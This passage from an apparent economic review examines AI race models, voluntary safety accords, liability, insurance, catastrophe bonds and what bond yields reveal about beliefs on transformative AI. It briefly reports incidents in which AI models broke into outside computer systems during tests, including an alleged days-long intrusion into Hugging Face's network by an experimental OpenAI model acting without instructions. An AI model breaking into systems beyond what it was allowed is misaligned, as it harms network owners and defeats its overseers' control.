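The difference has two causes. First, a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' profits but considers only its own, so it demands three times the reduction in hazard to justify waiting. Second, speeding up gives the lab a better chance of taking the prize from its rivals. Under a common rule that advantage disappears, because all three labs finish together and one of them wins the prize whatever the date.

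| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row nearly bans capability research for almost six years by leaving it very little computing power. A rule that allowed only one year's delay would leave the risk at 47 percent. Gan chooses both rules to maximise the labs' joint profits and ignores the public's losses, so even the slower pace may still be too fast for everyone else.

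Competition and hazard that labs don't pay for both drive the race, and the share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing competition first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab must first pay for its own hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and competition explains the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, competition explains 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and the hazard that labs don't pay for explains more of the gap than competition does.

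One lab can do little alone. If it adopts the 0.06 percent limit, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since they expect competitors to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model with three labs, the others respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is worth less.

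In the model, risk rises with the number of labs. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five would put in 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Complete openness would lower the risk, because if every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish would also reach foreign competitors, which the model omits.

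### How far can we rely on the numbers?

Gan presents his figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from the scenario, and the 50 percent share for capability research is an assumption. He adjusts the strength of the contest until racing labs choose that share, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. It shows how strong the contest would have to be for them to do so.

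The adjustment fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. In either case, no strength of contest makes 50 percent a stable choice. The AI researchers in the survey that Leigh cites gave a median of 5 or 10 percent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. But a reader who accepts the researchers' median even for that case cannot use his main results. Speed would still be rewarded, but his method cannot determine by how much.

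These models start from an assumed hazard and derive what firms would do about it, so they are not evidence that AI is dangerous. If the true hazard were zero, a race would simply bring the technology sooner, and a common rule would only delay its benefits to customers.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Super intelligence is Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole system.

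The accord followed several incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems during tests. It is voluntary, although its text says that laws may make sense later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

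Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast the companies may go. In his model they therefore race as fast as before, because each still gains just as much from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

The audits might still lead companies to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the labs would offset part of the gain by going faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4 percent.

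Gan does not model how well the audits would work. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, which limits its value for the mutual reassurance that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals have done so.

### What do people do in a race?

Behavioural evidence is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a simple game about developing AI. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

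Unsafe choices also created a risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development half the time would face a 30 percent risk.

The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not behave significantly differently when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

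The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker because the effect of position after two safe choices was statistically significant only when the analysis took each player's first move into account.

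Since the researchers found these patterns only after their hypotheses had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. The patterns fit a coordination problem, in which a firm's caution depends on its rival's. But the experiment cannot show that competition increases risk-taking, because every participant had a competitor. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models the disaster hits everyone.

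### When rivals disagree about the danger

If the race is a coordination problem, the two firms may need only reliable information about each other, and neither would have a reason to break an agreement that both could check. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it.

Suppose that one of the two firms in the opening table believes the risk is 10 percent and the other believes it is 1 percent. The optimistic firm expects to gain about $40 billion by launching alone, so it will launch whatever the other does. The pessimistic firm would have held back if its rival had also put the risk at 10 percent. Knowing that its rival will launch, it expects to lose $100 billion by waiting and $78 billion by trying to launch first, so it joins the race. Better monitoring would only confirm that the rival will launch. An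 agreement to hold back would need either evidence that raises the optimistic firm's estimate of the risk or a penalty large enough to outweigh its expected $40 billion gain.

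## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risk?

The optimistic firm in the last example will hold back only if launching costs it more than the $40 billion it expects to gain. Many economists would look for a way to charge it that much before considering a ban. A developer that has to pay for the harm it may do can decide for itself whether to go ahead, as the owner of the smoky workshop could.

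### Could the people at risk strike a bargain?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the initial allocation of liability does not matter when bargaining costs almost nothing and everyone's rights are clear, as Akey and Appel (2020) note in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Suppose the law lets the workshop smoke. The neighbours lose $30 on each article and a filter costs $5, so both sides gain if the neighbours pay the owner $10 to fit one. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the owner buys the filter himself, so the law affects who pays for the filter but not whether it is fitted.

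Suppose the $1 trillion firm expects to earn $50 billion from a launch that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth $340 billion to Americans, or $1,000 each. If the firm has the right to launch, Americans could pay it $147 each not to. But anyone who doesn't pay is as safe as those who do, so most people will leave the payment to others. If the public did raise the money, other firms would have a reason to threaten launches of their own.

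If the public has the right to be safe, the firm needs everyone's consent. One person could block a launch that would benefit nearly everybody else, or hold out for most of the profit. The bargain would also have to include billions of people in other countries and everyone not yet born. Anyone who negotiated for the unborn would be a trustee of the kind Pigou had in mind, so the bargain would no longer be private.

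### A tax or a lawsuit

A government can charge the developer on everyone's behalf through a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that an activity does to other people. For a risk, the tax is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The tax on the launch above would be $340 billion, counting only American lives, and the firm would drop it. Officials would not have to know how to build a safer design, because the tax would give the firm a reason to find one. If the firm found a design that cut the risk to 1 in 100,000, the tax would fall to $34 billion and the launch would still earn $16 billion.

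But to set the tax, officials do have to know how safe the technology is. If they put the risk at 1 percent, the tax is $34 trillion. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, the way a tax office can measure smoke from a chimney.

The practical alternative is to tax something measurable that goes along with the danger. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses taxes on the electricity and water that data centres use, which utilities already record, and on the electricity capacity that they reserve. Tax authorities know how to collect and audit such taxes, and the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other legislation needs more. But officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing, and companies could move their computing to wherever the tax was lowest. A further problem for catastrophic risk is that the tax would discourage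 activity without rewarding care, since two laboratories that used the same amount of electricity would pay the same tax even if one had far better safeguards.

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Officials don't have to estimate the probability of harm in advance, because a court has to establish only what happened and what it cost. The developer makes the estimate instead, and it usually knows more about its own product than an official does. If it expects to pay for all the harm it might cause, it has as much reason as society does to prevent that harm, but this works only if it can pay.

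### A $1 billion firm and a $100 billion harm

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Its main example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

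If a firm with $1 billion of assets has a product with a 3 percent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $3 billion, but the firm's expected payment is only $30 million. The firm will therefore sell the product for any profit above $30 million.

Suppose a $27 million safety programme would cut the chance of harm from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $25 million in expected damages, so the firm would turn it down. The firm therefore takes only as much care as would be right if the product could do $1 billion of harm, a hundredth of the real amount.

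A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell shows. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the court expects the safety programme, the firm can avoid all liability by adopting it. Avoiding liability is worth $30 million to the firm, more than the programme costs, so it adopts the programme. If the firm had only $500 million of assets, it would skip the programme under either rule.

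Negligence rules also have gaps. The careful firm pays nothing towards the remaining 0.5 percent risk, which still amounts to $500 million of expected harm, so it may sell a product that should not be on the market. The court also has to know what counts as proper care, which is hard when a technology is new.

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance either. If our firm bought full cover, 99 percent of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. Shavell finds that a firm that cares only about its expected profit will buy no cover.

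### What Texas drillers did

The theory is that firms will behave better if the law puts more of their money at stake. Oil and gas wells are a good test, because a driller can extract the oil, go bankrupt and leave others to plug the well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private coverage for damage beyond their own assets, usually a bond, which guarantees that someone else will pay if the driller does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers base the price on a driller's finances and safety record. A driller with weak finances and a bad record would have to improve, pay a high price or leave the business.

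Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law as a natural experiment. Each firm had to comply from the month it renewed its annual licence, which the regulator had assigned, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because firms could not choose when to comply, Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that the rule raised the yearly rate at which firms left the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the rate rose from 16.5 percent to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it barely changed. Output from the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when they became subject to the rule.

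The environmental results were larger. Firms that left the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 percent, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active rigs. The blowout figure is the least reliable because it compares statewide totals before and after the law. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. He checked for other explanations and found that exits did not jump in neighbouring Louisiana and that the other rules Texas changed at the time were mostly procedural.

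Much of the improvement came from a change in who did the drilling. The American Economic Association notes that small drillers with the worst records left the market, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its costs to society may have been greater than its benefits. Making drillers pay for a risk they had not been paying for should have these effects.

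In 2015, bonds still covered only a sixth of what Texas spent on cleaning up abandoned wells, according to DeSmog's *Waves of Abandonment* (2021). A wealthy company can also get around such rules by selling an old well to a poor one, which is left with the clean-up costs. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue tend to pass to firms with low revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged afterwards. Taxpayers pay for some of the remaining clean-up. Mother Jones (2025) reports that the Biden administration pledged $4.7 billion in 2021 to help states deal with wells that have no known owner.

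### What chemical plants did

Companies often put risky work into a subsidiary, whose debts the parent company does not have to pay. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up toxic sites left behind by an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional appeals courts had already taken this narrow view, while others had held parents liable if they merely had the ability to control the subsidiary. The ruling therefore changed the law only in some parts of the country.

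Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, using records for 6,953 parent companies. They allowed for differences between parents and between chemicals, in effect comparing plants that had the same owner or used the same substance. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more.

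The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts. Investors also seem to have understood the ruling, since shares in the most exposed parent companies gained about 1 percent around the oral arguments.

These two cases are good evidence that firms respond to how much they can lose, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Drillers know what it costs to plug a well, and cleaning up a toxic site on the federal priority list costs $43 million on average. Insurers and courts had plenty of wells and sites to learn from. Neither study shows how a firm would respond to liability for something that has never happened.

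### The nuclear cap

Congress addressed the risk of a rare but enormous nuclear accident in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, American operators buy private insurance for each site, currently $500 million of coverage. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress can vote further relief.

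Supporters of the cap argue that private companies would not have built reactors if they faced unlimited claims that no insurer would cover. In return, victims of a serious accident can count on a large fund and do not have to prove negligence. Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. The public carries part of the risk regardless of the law, so a government may as well charge for it in advance.

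Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because others bear any harm above $16 billion. By Shavell's reasoning, the cap also weakens the incentive to take care, even for an operator rich enough to pay more. The shared layer weakens it further, because an operator whose reactor melts down contributes no more per reactor than its competitors do, though it also loses the plant. The federal government used to charge operators for indemnity too, at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output. As Trout points out, this fee gave operators no reason to do anything for safety except design a smaller plant.

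The private insurers have a better record. By the 1970s they had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000 years. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude. Insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, and critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. But public inspectors also inspected these plants, so nobody can say how much of that fall was due to the insurers.

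### Damages for near misses

Most proposals for AI try to collect money from the developer before a catastrophe bankrupts it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Suppose a system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected cost of the larger harm was $100 million, so a developer charged for both that risk and the actual damage would pay $110 million. It can afford this, and expecting such payments gives it a reason to avoid near misses.

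Trout has several objections. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Small harms that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. Juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and their estimates would vary widely. Because the awards would be so unpredictable, developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. A catastrophe may also occur without a near miss beforehand.

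### What can an insurer correct?

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay $100 billion has a reason to take the full amount into account, and it does so in the premiums it charges developers.

The benefit of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the customer's precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to him. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can observe his precautions, the same cut saves him $500 in premiums. If the insurer cannot observe them, his premium stays the same whatever he does, and insurance makes him more careless than before, a problem economists call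 moral hazard.

Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that only people with enough assets may take part in an activity. The asset rule does not make anyone less careful, but it excludes people who lack the assets even if they could do the activity safely. In AI, it would also leave fewer firms competing, which Dziuda recommends for other reasons.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that its coverage creates. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, argues that insurers help most where the policyholder was already too careless. Frontier AI developers fit this description because they race one another and might be unable to pay for a disaster. They are also young companies, which tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

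Some precedents are encouraging. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout also cites insurers' support for electrical standards, crash ratings and airbags. But he reports that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stop investigators from telling a client what went wrong, so that no evidence of negligence exists. This reduces the risk of paying damages but makes another breach more likely.

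The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that reward safety. Trout replies that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them, which they could never do with a reactor, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would restrain the industry as a whole. Trout is right that such a premium would restrain activity, but it has the same fault as a tax on electricity, because a careful company pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

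Insurers would also be unable to pay for a harm as large as the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is about 500 times the $32.5 billion that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers. After those attacks, insurers restricted cover for terrorism or stopped selling it, and the US government had to step in.

Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. He would bar them from using a subsidiary as their insurer, because it would not be independent enough to check its parent. Mutuals have worked for nuclear operators and have a strong interest in policing their members. But a mutual of AI companies would draw its capital from an industry that an AI catastrophe would ruin.

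### A fee for every training run

Trout's earlier proposal uses a government insurer, which does not depend on private capital. Any developer that wanted to train a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee based on the risk of disaster. The government would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

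Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts are paid more for answers that prove more common than people predicted. An expert who believes that most others will be honest then does best by being honest too. A developer's answers would not affect its own fee, though they could raise its rivals' fees.

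Some of the money would go back into safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million to the same project, but nothing if one developer gave the whole $4 million.

Trout admits that both mechanisms need more testing. They are vulnerable to collusion, which would be easy for a handful of developers. The scoring method also rewards experts for saying what they believe, whether or not it is correct, so if most of them are wrong about the danger, the fee will be wrong too.

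### Investors and rivals as insurers

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from the financial markets, to which insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which helps pay for the damage.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates what AI developers would have to pay investors to take on some of this risk. If investors expected to lose 2 percent of their money a year, they would demand yearly payments of 10 to 14 percent because they know so little about the risk. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Companies with better safety ratings would pay less.

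Even the larger fund would cover only half a percent of a $100 billion harm. The proposal projects a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still at most 5 percent of that harm. Investors might also be reluctant, because an AI disaster would probably lower the price of their technology shares at the same time. Setting the terms of payment is also difficult. A fund that pays only after a court assigns blame pays slowly, while one that pays automatically needs a measurable event that reliably signals a catastrophe.

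*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damage, the other developers would owe the rest, with riskier firms paying more. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and to share its safety tools. This resembles the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act, but in Friedman's main version the firm at fault pays everything it has before anyone else contributes. This limits moral hazard, since no firm can count on its rivals to save it from bankruptcy.

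Friedman acknowledges that the scheme does nothing unless courts first find somebody liable. He does not discuss how it might affect a race. In the model of strategic preemption described earlier, a catastrophe fails to deter because it costs the follower as much as the leader. Damages that only the leader had to pay would be a stronger deterrent. With the same figures as before, a leader that stood to lose another $500 billion in damages would go first only if the technology was worth more than about $67 billion, up from $11 billion. If the follower also stood to lose another $500 billion, the threshold would drop back to $11 billion. So although shared liability gives rivals a reason to agree on safety before a race, it could remove a reason to wait once the race has begun.

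### Exclusions and lawsuits in 2026

Insurers are moving away from these risks. Trout reported in January 2026 that some had begun to exclude AI from their policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they needed. Insurers were unwilling to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms far smaller than a catastrophe. He expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do. Some start-ups are trying to fill the gap, but no outside insurer yet charges leading developers a premium that reflects the worst harm they could cause.

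The law is also unsettled. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have clarified when developers are liable for certain catastrophic harms. A later California law requires major AI companies to tell the government about their safeguards, which might help a future plaintiff but does not establish who is liable.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). It also seeks to hold the company's head, Sam Altman, personally liable. If that claim succeeded, executives could no longer assume that only the company's assets were at risk.

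California's suit against OpenAI bears more directly on catastrophic risk. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks, including that of the AI company Hugging Face, and the breach lasted for days, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement on a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI. California sued on 16 November. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

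The case will test whether a court will hold a developer responsible for what its system did without instructions, while the developer can still pay for the damage. It also avoids one obstacle to ordinary lawsuits, because a state can sue on behalf of millions of people who would never sue individually. But if the court bases the award only on the harm done, OpenAI will pay nothing for the risk that a similar failure might do much greater harm next time. Weil's punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for that risk, but no American court has yet awarded damages of this kind.

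### Charging before the launch

All these methods work less well as the harm approaches extinction. Governments usually act as the insurer of last resort because they can tax and borrow after a disaster. But Trout notes that they too would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, after an existential disaster.

Compulsory insurance would not make developers pay for the risk of extinction, even though they would pay the premium in advance. An insurer sets the premium to cover the claims it expects to pay, and extinction produces no claims, so a competitive insurer would charge nothing to cover it. Catastrophe bonds have the same flaw. An investor would sell cover against human extinction for a tiny yearly payment, because he would never lose his money in any future he lived to see. The bond's price would therefore give no information about the danger.

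A refundable deposit works for oil wells, but it would not work for a catastrophe that would destroy the developer. The developer would get its money back in every outcome it survived, so the deposit would cost it only the interest.

The remaining option is a nonrefundable fee that the developer pays before the launch or before training the model. If the fee for the $50 billion launch equalled the Pigouvian tax, the firm would go ahead at a risk of 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 10,000. Some worthwhile projects would also stop because, as Shavell observes, people cannot pay in advance out of gains they have not yet made.

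Like a price, a fee of this kind rewards safety, because a developer that can prove its design is safer pays less. But whoever estimates the probability largely decides whether the launch happens. Raising the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 has the same effect as a ban, and no accident or court case can show which figure was right before it is too late. Limiting how fast developers may advance would avoid having to put a price on extinction, though somebody would still have to choose the limit.

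## Do investors and company charters restrain dangerous projects?

A developer of advanced technology may spend billions of dollars before it makes a profit, and most of that money comes from investors. Investors could refuse to fund a project they thought too dangerous. They have a reason to refuse if the danger lowers the value of what they own, or if they care about the people at risk.

### A correct forecast that earns nothing

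In most markets, people can profit from foreseeing trouble. A trader who expects a drought buys wheat, sells it at a higher price when the harvest fails, and has more money to back her next forecast. Her purchases also raise the price before the drought, which encourages others to save grain.

No asset does this for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect, as with catastrophe bonds. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes more generally that both the bettors and the currency may be missing from an extreme future. It mentions the economist Robin Hanson's partial solution, a market in tickets to a survival shelter. Ticket prices would rise with the perceived chance of disaster, but only of a disaster that people in the shelter could survive.

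A pessimist can also bet by borrowing. Suppose she believes there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die within a year, and an optimist who sees no danger lends her $100 for a year at 5 percent interest. She can spend $100 now and expects to repay only $94.50. But she pays the optimist $5 in interest each year that the world survives, and if the catastrophe happens, they both die. Whatever the true risk, money therefore moves towards the optimist for as long as the market exists. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* likewise argues that markets can do little to discipline people's beliefs about such risks.

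### What interest rates might reveal

If many people thought like the pessimist, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. People who expected to be much richer soon would do the same. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to work out what investors expect from AI. Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

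$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and $g$ is the economy's growth rate. The discount rate $\rho$ includes the chance of not living to enjoy one's savings, and $\sigma$ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If $\rho$ is 1 percent and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, a common benchmark for the effect of transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31 percent. With growth still at 2 percent, a 28 percent yearly hazard of extinction would also raise the rate to 31 percent, because the hazard adds to $\rho$.

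Real interest rates are far below that. In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared the 30-year American rate at the end of 2022, which was 1.6 percent, with a simple model's predictions. They used a forecast that gave transformative AI a yearly chance of 2 percent at first and 4 percent later, and assumed a 15 percent chance that such AI would cause extinction. The model predicted a 30-year rate of 5.9 percent, or 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI. An even chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that either investors did not expect such AI soon or investors were badly wrong.

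Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought monetary policy probably explained the rise since the pandemic, and that investors still did not seem to expect an economic explosion within the next five or ten years.

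The evidence for the formula is stronger for rapid growth than for extinction. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before high growth. For extinction, Chow and colleagues had to rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected others to outlive them, and someone who fears human extinction may still save in case it does not happen.

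The link between growth and interest rates is also open to dispute. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new kinds of goods, people have a reason to save now to buy them later.

Even if the theory is right, interest rates cannot restrain a particular project. In the model, increasing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100 percent raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because investors save little in either case. A high rate would therefore show that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

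A rise in interest rates also affects every borrower, and it most hurts projects that pay off late. If rates rose by three percentage points, a developer that borrowed $10 billion would pay another $300 million a year, which is little to a firm that expects $50 billion from a launch. The same rise, from 3.5 to 6.5 percent, would cut the present value of £1 million of protection thirty years from now from £356,000 to £151,000. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a similar problem in people's own choices, where a higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

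### Thirty model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. They studied the yields of American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it.

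Bond yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors had taken each release as a sign that either great wealth or catastrophe was closer, yields should have risen.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. Fewer than 1 in 100 random sets gave a result as extreme as the real one for ten-year bonds in the three weeks before and after each release. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the pooled result was still significant over this window, but not over six weeks on each side.

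They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. The forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Only the first group showed a significant fall in yields, which makes it more likely that the bonds were responding to news of faster AI progress.

It is less clear why bond yields fell. In a simple model, the fall implies that the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 percentage points, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. It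 would also be odd if investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance, each time AI advanced faster than expected.

Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds would be equally worthless after extinction. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. For long-term bonds, the ratio did change around the releases, so beliefs about extinction cannot fully explain the price changes.

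Other economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. In Maresca's model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

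Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept on their own computers but rose around the release of models that anyone could download. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. AI news does not explain the rise, because the study's four measures of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases.

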